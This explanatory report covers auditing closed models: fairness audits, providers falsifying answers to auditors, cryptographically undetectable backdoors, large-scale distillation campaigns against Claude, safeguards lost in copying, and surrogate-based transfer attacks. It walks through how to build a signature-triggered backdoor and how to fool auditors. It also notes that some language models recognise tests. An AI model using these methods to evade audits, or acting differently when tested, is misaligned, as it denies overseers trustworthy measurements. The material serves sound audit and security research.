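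Most models can't produce every pattern of decisions. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with a model that stores decisions for a limited number of people and refuses everyone else. If the lender refused all four applicants in the audit and its model can store only one approval, the gap must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the diameter falls from 1.2 to 0.4. But an auditor who doesn't know the model's family can't rule out any pattern, so the diameter stays at 1.2.

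Many large models can memorise arbitrary labels and still predict well on new cases. The paper extends the claim about random sampling to these models, but proves only a lower bound on the diameter. This doesn't show that random sampling reaches that bound, so the claim is less well supported for them.

In their experiments, they measured a model's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small trees) on three data sets, auditing a random tenth of each. The diameter rose with capacity and, at full capacity, came close to the maximum of 2 on income data and student records. The effect was weaker on COMPAS, where no model's capacity exceeded 0.2. Linear models and perceptrons had very small diameters on the two larger data sets, but not on the 395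 student records, which even simple models could fit.

The settings that predicted best on the two larger data sets were also easy to audit. But a company could keep a flexible model by choosing the hardest setting to audit within the same family, and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. Using that flexibility to discriminate could reduce accuracy more, because the comparison takes the most accurate model at each setting, and the model with the largest gap may predict much worse.

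### The unfairness that a finite audit leaves possible

In August 2026, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company can always widen the gap after an audit of B people. They count the people whose decisions the company would want to reverse, which are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other. If there are N of them, even the best-chosen audit leaves room for an increase of at least

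(N − B) / s,

where s is the size of the larger group. As in the theorem on random sampling, the company can use any model that keeps the recorded answers.

Suppose the certified model approves 60% of the favoured group and 50% of the other, in a population of 1,000. With two groups of 500, N is 200 + 250 = 450. With 900 people in the favoured group and 100 in the other, N is 360 + 50 = 410. The table gives, in percentage points, the smallest increase the auditor can hold the company to.

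| Queries | Groups of 500 and 500 | Groups of 900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 86 | 70 |
| 100 | 70 | 34 |
| 400 | 10 | 1 |

The imbalance in group size helps the auditor here because each decision in a group of 100 changes that group's approval rate by one percentage point. The best strategy is to ask about the small group's 50 approvals first. The formula understates the increase for small budgets because it divides by the size of the larger group. With 20 queries, it guarantees only 43 points, while the steps of the proof give 70.

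A real auditor will do worse than the table, because picking these people requires knowing the decisions in advance. A random 100 people from two groups of 500 would include about 45 of the 450, which leaves an increase of 81 points instead of 70. (Choosing queries matters here, unlike in the theorem of Godinot and colleagues, because Verma and colleagues count only changes that widen the gap.)

The ideal audit set would also be very unrepresentative, since it would contain only refusals from one group and approvals from the other. In a second version, the gap among the people in the audit must be within a tolerance α of the certified model's true gap. If the auditor takes half the queries from each group, the minimum increase for two equal groups of size s becomes

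(N − (B/2)(1 + t)) / s, where t is the certified gap plus α.

For 100 queries and two groups of 500, the formula gives 78.5 points at a tolerance of 0.05 and 77 points at 0.2. A looser tolerance slightly helps the auditor, who can use more of the queries on the decisions the company wants to reverse. The paper's introduction mistakenly states the opposite, but the proof and the logistic regression experiments support this result. The formula ignores the gap's direction, so the auditor's best set makes the wrong group look favoured. If the set must show the right group as favoured, the same reasoning gives 80.5 points instead of 78.5.

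Verma and colleagues also searched for the most biased logistic regression models and small neural networks that were still consistent with an audit. The increases in bias were always smaller than the formulas give, because these models can't produce every pattern of answers. On COMPAS, a company limited to logistic regression could hardly widen the gap after an audit of more than about 50 people. A query audit is therefore much more useful to a regulator who can hold a company to a simple type of model.

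### Checking answers against other evidence

The discussion so far assumes that the company answers truthfully during the audit, but it may need to change only a few answers to hide a gap between groups. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the number grows with the size of the gap and the size of the smallest group in the audit. To hide a gap of 10 points, a company has to change about 351 answers if the audit covers 3,506 people from each group, but only 10 if the smaller group has 100 people. Unequal group sizes therefore make it easier to lie during the audit, although they help an auditor limit later changes.

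Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that no analysis of the answers alone can expose this, because an honest and fair company could have given the same ones. They propose comparing the interface built for auditors with a second source, such as the website that ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly. For example, a hiring website may receive only a CV, while the audit interface has a field for gender, so the auditor must infer gender from first names. If that inference is right 94.2% of the time, an honest company will produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. It will produce more than 12 less than 5% of the time, so a count that high is evidence of manipulation.

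In a simulation of this, an income classifier favoured men, and the company passed the audit by changing 32% of women's refusals to approvals. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the audit had a 70% chance of catching the company. The paper's formula implies near-certain detection here, but it assumes that 32% of all compared answers are false, whereas the company changed only some of the women's refusals. With about 340 comparisons, the audit caught the company every time, but its estimate of fairness was less precise.

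This method needs a second source that the company doesn't adjust for the auditor. The auditor must also estimate the normal rate of mismatches from independent data, because a company that supplied the rate could overstate it and hide its false answers among the expected errors. A company that alters answers to hinder copying could cause mismatches without meaning to deceive the auditor.

An auditor without a second source can still check whether the answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues give the auditor a set of cases with known correct answers and a limit on how many errors an honest model would make. Suppose an audit covers 500 people from each group, and the company hides a 10-point gap by changing 50 refusals to approvals. If honest models are wrong in 10% of cases and every change adds an error, the error rate rises to 15%. The auditor will notice this if the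 limit is 12%, but not if honest models vary so much that the limit has to be 20%.

The cases must stay secret, because a company that knows them and the limit can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. The test also fails if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because making the company's answers fairer then brings them closer to the correct ones.

In experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the whole gap, by applying standard methods for making models fairer only to the auditor's queries. The researchers then gave the auditor up to 5,000 labelled cases. With enough of these, the company could no longer hide a gap in a model that judged whether people were smiling, an easy task on which honest models have similar error rates. In the other three tests, the company could still hide some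 unfairness.

More recent proposals try to stop the company from learning which answers will be audited. The protocol in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* prevents it from tailoring its changes to the audit set. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes one way to do this, which hides the audit set in a larger set of candidates using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries without revealing which ones. The company would then have to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which gives people who know what decisions they actually received more chances to contradict it. But it could still run a separate, fairer model for the whole set. The same paper also raises the problem that one of several cooperating auditors may be working for the company. Cryptographic proofs can show that such an auditor computed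 a result correctly, but not that the auditor entered the model's real answers.

### Outvoting false answers

Ajarra and Basu propose a robust version of their bias-probe algorithm, in which the auditor asks about many similar pairs of people and takes the most common answer instead of relying on the answer for one pair. On COMPAS data, they simulated a company that falsified each answer with 40% probability, choosing the false answers that most distorted the estimated gap.

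| Method | Error with honest answers | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust bias probes | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Reconstruction | 0 | 0.074 |

In five runs, the company never concealed its unfairness from the robust method, but it did conceal it from reconstruction once. The error of Yan and Zhang's method rose from 0.03 to 0.05 under an attack with a probability of at most 12%.

The guarantee behind the robust method depends on two assumptions. Whatever has happened so far in the audit, the chance that the next answer is false must be below one half. Similar pairs must also usually have the same true answer, and the auditor has to group them before the audit begins. If p is the chance of a false answer and r the chance that a similar pair has a different true answer, each vote is wrong with a probability of at most

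β = p + r − p·r,

which must be below one half. The number of votes needed grows with 1/(1 − 2β)². With p = 0.4 and r = 0.05, β is 0.43, and the paper's formula gives at least 377 votes for a single pair. Yet the paper also says that each group contained only 256 similar pairs and that the algorithm never asked about the same one twice. The COMPAS experiment can't have followed both descriptions, so it is encouraging but doesn't test the guarantee as stated.

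The first assumption is the more serious weakness. A company that runs a separate model for the auditor can give the same false answer to every similar pair, rather than falsifying answers at random, and voting will then select the false answer. Language models add a further difficulty because some can recognise a test without instruction from the company.

### Backdoors that no query will find

A company may also not know what its model does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another firm to train its loan classifier. The firm adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by slightly altering the application. The firm could then sell approvals to customers by telling them which final digits to use in the loan amount.

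The backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

1. The firm trains a normal classifier and adds a signature check that uses the public key.
2. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as its signature.
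3. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, the model returns the normal decision.
4. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever decision the firm wants.

An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which this model differs from the normal one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find even one such input, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Even seeing some altered applications wouldn't help the auditor make a new one. An auditor who could read the model's code might notice the signature check but still couldn't pass it.

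A surrogate built from queries will therefore copy the normal classifier without the backdoor. In a random check, it can agree with the original model on practically all real applicants and still be wrong about every application that carries a valid signature. An attacker who steals the model this way can't get the backdoor either.

For the same reason, such a backdoor barely affects a parity gap measured on ordinary applicants. It would matter if the company could add the signatures itself, for example in the reference numbers on one group's applications. An auditor who invented applications would miss the backdoor, but one who resubmitted real applicants' complete records would trigger it and could see its effect.

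Full access to the parameters doesn't always help. In the same paper, the researchers planted backdoors in two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient test can tell these networks from clean ones, even with all the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors in deep networks that no test can detect, however much computing power it uses. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built similar backdoors for modern architectures but only conjecture that detection is infeasible.

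A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which cancels small alterations. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration that triggers the backdoor, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Further training may not disable the backdoor, because they also show how to build a network that such training leaves unchanged.

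*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, as many known attacks on language models do. If a model can learn to recognise the triggers through training, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn to recognise them too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The limit doesn't apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because they don't enter through labels. Even where it applies, the defender needs the model's weights and a supply of working triggers, and an auditor who can only send queries has neither.

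## Copying at industrial scale and preparing attacks

The people who copy closed language models on the largest scale collect millions of written answers and train another model on them, rather than trying to recover the weights. Training on answers was also the most productive method in the experiment by Nie and colleagues. Other attackers want a copy only so they can practise attacks on it.

### The reported campaigns

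OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs after DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, cites a Google report of a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract a model's reasoning.

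Anthropic published the most detailed account up to that point on February 23, 2026. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Most of the prompts concerned coding, software tools and reasoning over many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

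Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures. It covered seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
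| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, over 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The two accusations cover overlapping periods, so their figures can't be added. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5. Either the campaign became much larger or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba.

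An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers without telling them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anyone who audited Moonshot's Kimi model through its public service at the time may have been measuring Claude without knowing it.

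Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and information from other firms. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its logs.

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI backed the accusations in a joint advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it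 leaves out the cost of acquiring this data.

The dates in the advisory can't all be right. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, long after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but that would still have been after the stated period.

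### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported in February that none of the three laboratories had responded. Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that in June Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment even from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

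The Chinese government has answered more forcefully. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also said that Chinese models had followed American ones very quickly, that some already led the world, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry rejected the September advisory as groundless too, and called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies using distillation as a pretext.

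The ministry is right that the practice is common. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by the American model developer Nathan Lambert, quotes this exchange and adds that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models owe a great deal to Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But the ministry's July statement doesn't mention fraudulent accounts, which most clearly separate the alleged campaigns from ordinary practice. Some evidence also comes from China itself, in papers from 2024 to 2026 on distilling the reasoning of leading models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes these papers, many of them by researchers with ties to the military or the defence industry.

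### What training on answers passes on

A copier usually starts from a model that can already write fluently and fine-tunes it on pairs of prompts and answers. Training adjusts the surrogate's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ ln g(next token | prompt and answer so far),

where g is the probability the surrogate gives to the token that the target actually wrote, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the collected answers. If the surrogate gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.92, and it falls to zero only if both probabilities reach 1. The target's parameters don't appear anywhere in this formula. Nor do prompts that the copier never sent, so what the surrogate does with those depends on its starting model and on how far the lessons generalise.

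Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told US senators that distillation can replace or speed up some stages of building a model but can't steal a whole one (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A thief who took the file of weights, probably several terabytes for a leading model, would have all of the model's capabilities at once, whereas a distiller still has to train a model.

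The best public measurements of which capabilities transfer to the copy come from DeepSeek's own use of the method, in which it trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
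|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second copy | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME problems. An auditor or buyer who tested only MATH would greatly overestimate how close the copies are to R1. The scores also don't show how much distillation added, because the Qwen models could already solve some of the problems. Epoch AI also compared the computing power needed to reach the same scores with and without distillation. It found that distillation reduced the computing power needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

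Anthropic makes the broader claim, based on its own research, that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, since general reasoning helps with almost any task, but Anthropic's September report gives no measurements. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu tried to distil the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the model's stronger safeguards degraded the answers so much.

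Government tests of Kimi K3 give some idea of how close an alleged copy comes to the most capable US models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the results in July 2026 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 real vulnerabilities in a browser engine, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best US models did so in about 20 cases.

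These results fit an April 2026 White House memorandum, which said that such copies don't match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) objected that this was no longer consistently true and cited the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. The later tests support the memorandum, at least for Kimi K3 and cyberattacks. But they compare finished models, so they can't show which of Kimi K3's abilities came from American outputs and which from Moonshot's own work.

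### Lost safeguards

Safeguards are easy to lose in copying because a copier who collects solutions to coding and mathematics problems sees few refusals. Some safeguards are also separate from the model that answers. Anthropic, for instance, uses classifiers to block certain requests, and training on Claude's answers doesn't copy the classifiers. In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely" to retain its safeguards, and by September it was stating without qualification that the safeguards don't transfer.

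Jahan and Sun (2025) measured the loss directly in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and fine-tuned an open Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. They then gave three models 50 prompts asking for dangerous or unethical medical help.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Share |
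|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 23 of 50 | 46% |
| Meditron, the target | 33 of 50 | 66% |
| The copy | 43 of 50 | 86% |

Because the test used only 50 prompts, the 20-point difference between the copy and the target has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The 40-point difference between the copy and its own starting model is much more certain. Meditron was hardly a safe model to begin with, so the experiment is little evidence of how a well-protected model's refusals would survive copying. It shows that training on harmless answers can destroy the starting model's own safeguards.

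The experiment doesn't show that the target's answers were to blame, because Jahan and Sun didn't train a comparison model on harmless medical text from another source. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) points to a different cause. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's text from their own. Distillation on harmless data weakened refusals in several model families when the student's training text contained these markers, but did little damage when only the teacher used them. The copier's formatting of the training data therefore mattered more than what the teacher wrote.

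Unwanted traits can also pass into a copy. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a student model picked up hidden traits of a deliberately altered teacher from training data unrelated to those traits. In those experiments, this worked only if teacher and student started from the same or a closely matched base model. Someone copying a closed model usually can't meet that condition, so the risk is greater inside a laboratory that distils its own models.

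A copier can also add safeguards. In an evaluation published by NIST (2026), CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against attempts to bypass its safeguards. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in the joint UK and US tests. In either case, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, and they could do so even if copying had preserved all of the target's refusals.

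### How much distillation matters

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. CNAS similarly argues that, for skilled companies in a cutthroat market, spending so much on distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help them. CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to break free of their "reliance on shortcuts", and suggests that China's weak industry for expert-written training data leaves its developers more dependent on the outputs of American models.

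The scale of the copying is good evidence that the companies value the data, but, as CNAS acknowledges, it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without it. A direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside analysts also have neither the data nor the starting model.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated the February campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this was enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's later training, though he didn't consider it a crucial factor. CNAS says that an equal share for each of the three companies would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI believes DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. On Lambert's figures,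 each share would be 8 to 21 times that amount.

Equal shares are also unrealistic, because DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. Lambert thought its 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek nevertheless made some of China's most powerful models, so heavy distillation of Claude could hardly explain its success. Both arguments are now less convincing. Anthropic's later figure for DeepSeek is 80 times as high and covers only 14 days. On Lambert's assumption, even 150,000 exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. However, much of the later traffic came from DeepSeek's customers, and none of it can explain models that DeepSeek had already released.

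Lambert's stronger argument is that imitation now contributes a smaller share of a model's final performance, because developers do more reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that another model's answers help most at the start of training, when they teach a model the general form of good reasoning or introduce it to a new field. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model tries problems and learns from its own successes and failures. It has to generate those attempts itself, so developers can't simply buy them from a competitor. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher, for reasons that are poorly understood.

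Beren, who also develops models, agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason but not the main source of Chinese progress. CNAS replies in effect that the stages reinforce each other, because a model with a better start solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning and so learns more from them. Developers can also use a competitor's model to grade the attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, although Lambert doubts that this helps much.

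The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16. In its September report, Anthropic describes only Zhipu's attempt to extract data from Fable.

Toner takes a middle position, that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She also credits genuine innovation, hacking and the movement of researchers between companies. Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying the boost. Its analysis weakly suggests that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad capabilities several-fold, which would narrow but not close the roughly tenfold gap in computing between the leading laboratories and their poorer rivals. That would make distillation more important than Lambert suggests in calling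 it non-crucial, but less important than the agencies suggest in calling it "core". Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects that losing access would set some laboratories back only temporarily, and that independent ones would suffer more than the big technology companies.

The dispute is partly about terminology. Lambert wants to call the disputed conduct "jailbreaking or abuse" because academics and small companies depend on ordinary distillation, and a campaign against "distillation attacks" could harm them too. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face similarly asked policymakers in a July 24 letter not to confuse legitimate development with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Like Anthropic, these companies have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to model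 developers, and Hugging Face hosts open models.

Sokhansanj separates distilling a model from stealing it, because a distiller doesn't break into the owner's systems or take the weights, and receives the kind of answers any paying customer could get. He therefore argues for acting against false identities and evasion of access controls, and for having CAISI study whether distillation spreads dangerous capabilities. He allowed that the case would be different if distillers could obtain hidden reasoning in full, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic has since reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot obtained Claude's hidden reasoning. If that is right, they still didn't take the weights, but they took more than the answers a paying customer could get.

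### Rehearsing attacks on a copy

Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 tries to find one input that fools a fraud filter. The owner could notice and block that many tries on the filter itself, but never sees those made on a surrogate, the attacker's approximate copy of the filter. The attacker can also use the surrogate's parameters to compute which change to an input would be most effective. If 84% of the inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the filter, the attacker needs about 1.2 queries to the filter per success, plus the queries used to build the surrogate.

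The 84% figure comes from a classic demonstration, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers on commercial services, then attacked them using only the labels the services returned. The method works in rounds.

1. The attacker collects a small set of images, gets the target's label for each and trains a surrogate.
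2. For each image, the attacker computes how to alter the pixels so that the surrogate's score for that label changes fastest. The altered images show where the surrogate most needs to learn the target's behaviour.
3. The attacker gets the target's labels for the altered images and retrains the surrogate on the whole set. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.
4. The attacker alters images to make the finished surrogate misclassify them, and sends the results to the target.

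| Service hosting the target | Surrogate | Queries | Altered images the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network | 6,400 | 84.24% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |

The alterations were noticeable, but people could still read the digits. These are old results on an easy task, but they remain instructive. The MetaMind surrogate was useful for preparing attacks even though it recognised only about 81% of digits correctly, which made it a poor product.

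Two linear models show why a rough copy can be enough to prepare an attack. Suppose the target decides by the sign of w·x + b and the surrogate has weights v. The attacker moves an input towards the surrogate's boundary in the direction of v. If θ is the angle between v and w, only a fraction cos θ of each step moves the input towards the target's boundary, so the attacker has to change the input 1/cos θ times as much as someone who knew w.

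Fidelity determines the angle θ between the two boundaries in the simplest case, where both pass through the centre of a cloud of inputs that is equally dense in every direction. The two models then disagree on a fraction θ/180° of the inputs.

| Fidelity | Angle between the models | Extra change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8° | 0.05% |
| 90% | 18° | 5% |
| 75% | 45° | 41% |
| 60% | 72° | 224% |
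| 50% | 90° | The attack never works |

Someone using a copied model to prepare attacks gains a lot when its fidelity rises from 60% to 90%, but little when it rises from 90% to 99%. Those last nine points matter much more to a thief who wants to sell accurate predictions or an auditor who wants to measure a small parity gap. Fidelity is a less reliable guide to an attack's success with neural networks, because two of them can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still respond differently to small changes. Yet models trained separately on the same task with similar data often share weaknesses, so some attacks prepared on one model work against another without querying it first.

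Attacks also transfer between language models. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models could sometimes defeat those of closed ones. However, a surrogate distilled from harmless answers is a poor model of the target's safeguards because it has learned almost nothing about what the target refuses. To copy the refusals too, an attacker would have to send many harmful requests, which the target's owner is more likely to notice than questions about mathematics.

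Auditors use surrogates for the same kind of search, but to report the failures they find. If a system fails on one input in 1,000, an auditor who sends random inputs needs about 84,000 queries to find 84 failures. An auditor with a surrogate as good as the one for MetaMind could find 84 with 100 queries, plus those used to build the surrogate. These failures would be real but, as with red teaming, they wouldn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use. The auditor also has to confirm each failure on the target. In Jahan and Sun's test, the copy gave unsafe answers to at least ten prompts that the original had handled safely.

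## Rate limits, detection and altered answers

An owner who wants to stop copying can limit how many queries each customer sends, check who the customers are, look for suspicious patterns, make each answer less precise or less complete, or give worse answers to suspects. All of these defences also affect auditors, who send many of the same queries, and a few hamper auditors more than thieves. Most evidence on how well the defences work comes from the companies that use them. Zhou and colleagues, who reviewed 120 studies of language model services, found that researchers test defences on live services less than half as often as they test attacks.

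### How many queries to allow

A limit on queries is useful if thieves need far more of them than honest customers do. The table lists some audits and some cases of copying in order of how many queries each used.

| Task | Queries |
|---|---|
| Copy the lender's credit model from its probabilities | 3 |
| Estimate one gap in GPT-4.1-mini to within 0.02, with BAFA | 340 |
| Copy a logistic regression trained on census records | 1,485 |
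| Copy a small language model's skill at school mathematics | 2,000 |
| Estimate a parity gap to within 0.05 by random sampling | 7,012 |
| DeepSeek's use of Claude, as reported in February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Three laboratories' use of Claude, as reported in February 2026 | 16 million |
| Alibaba's use of Claude from May to July 2026 | 151 million |

Broadly copying a large language model takes far more queries than auditing one by random sampling. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would be enough for about 2,300 such audits. If a provider limited each customer to 100,000 queries, an auditor could still run 14 audits, but a copier would get less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges.

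The difference is much smaller for narrow skills and rare behaviour. A thief who wants one skill may need only a few thousand answers, as in the mathematics experiment. An auditor looking for behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations needs about 300,000 conversations, twice DeepSeek's total in the February report.

Copying a small scoring model takes fewer queries than auditing it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression. A lender therefore couldn't set a query limit that prevented copying but allowed an audit. A limit of 50 queries per customer, for example, would prevent the audit but still allow the copy.

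A rate limit that permits an audit can still make it unreliable by slowing it down. At 100 queries a day, 7,012 queries take about 70 days. If the company updates its model during that time, the result combines answers from two models, and the measured gap may not match the gap in either one.

### Who the customers are

Providers often set rate limits per account, and copiers use many accounts. The campaigns in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges per account. In the June accusation against Alibaba, the average was about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Many ordinary customers send more than that. An honest auditor using a single account would need to send ten times as many queries as the average fraudulent account in the February campaigns.

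A provider can use query volume to distinguish copiers from auditors only if it can tell which accounts belong together. CNAS describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and says that such networks immediately replace any account the provider closes. Identity checks make each replacement more expensive. An auditor from a known institution can pass these checks easily but loses anonymity, which is a serious obstacle if the auditor wants to see what ordinary customers see.

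Linking accounts is harder when copiers spread their queries over several companies. A customer can reach the same model through its developer or a cloud provider, and each sees only its own part of the traffic. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model developers. The NSA, CISA and FBI want developers, cloud providers and resellers to share information about suspicious activity. This would help expose distributed campaigns, but it could also spread one company's mistake about an auditor to all the others.

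### What suspicious traffic looks like

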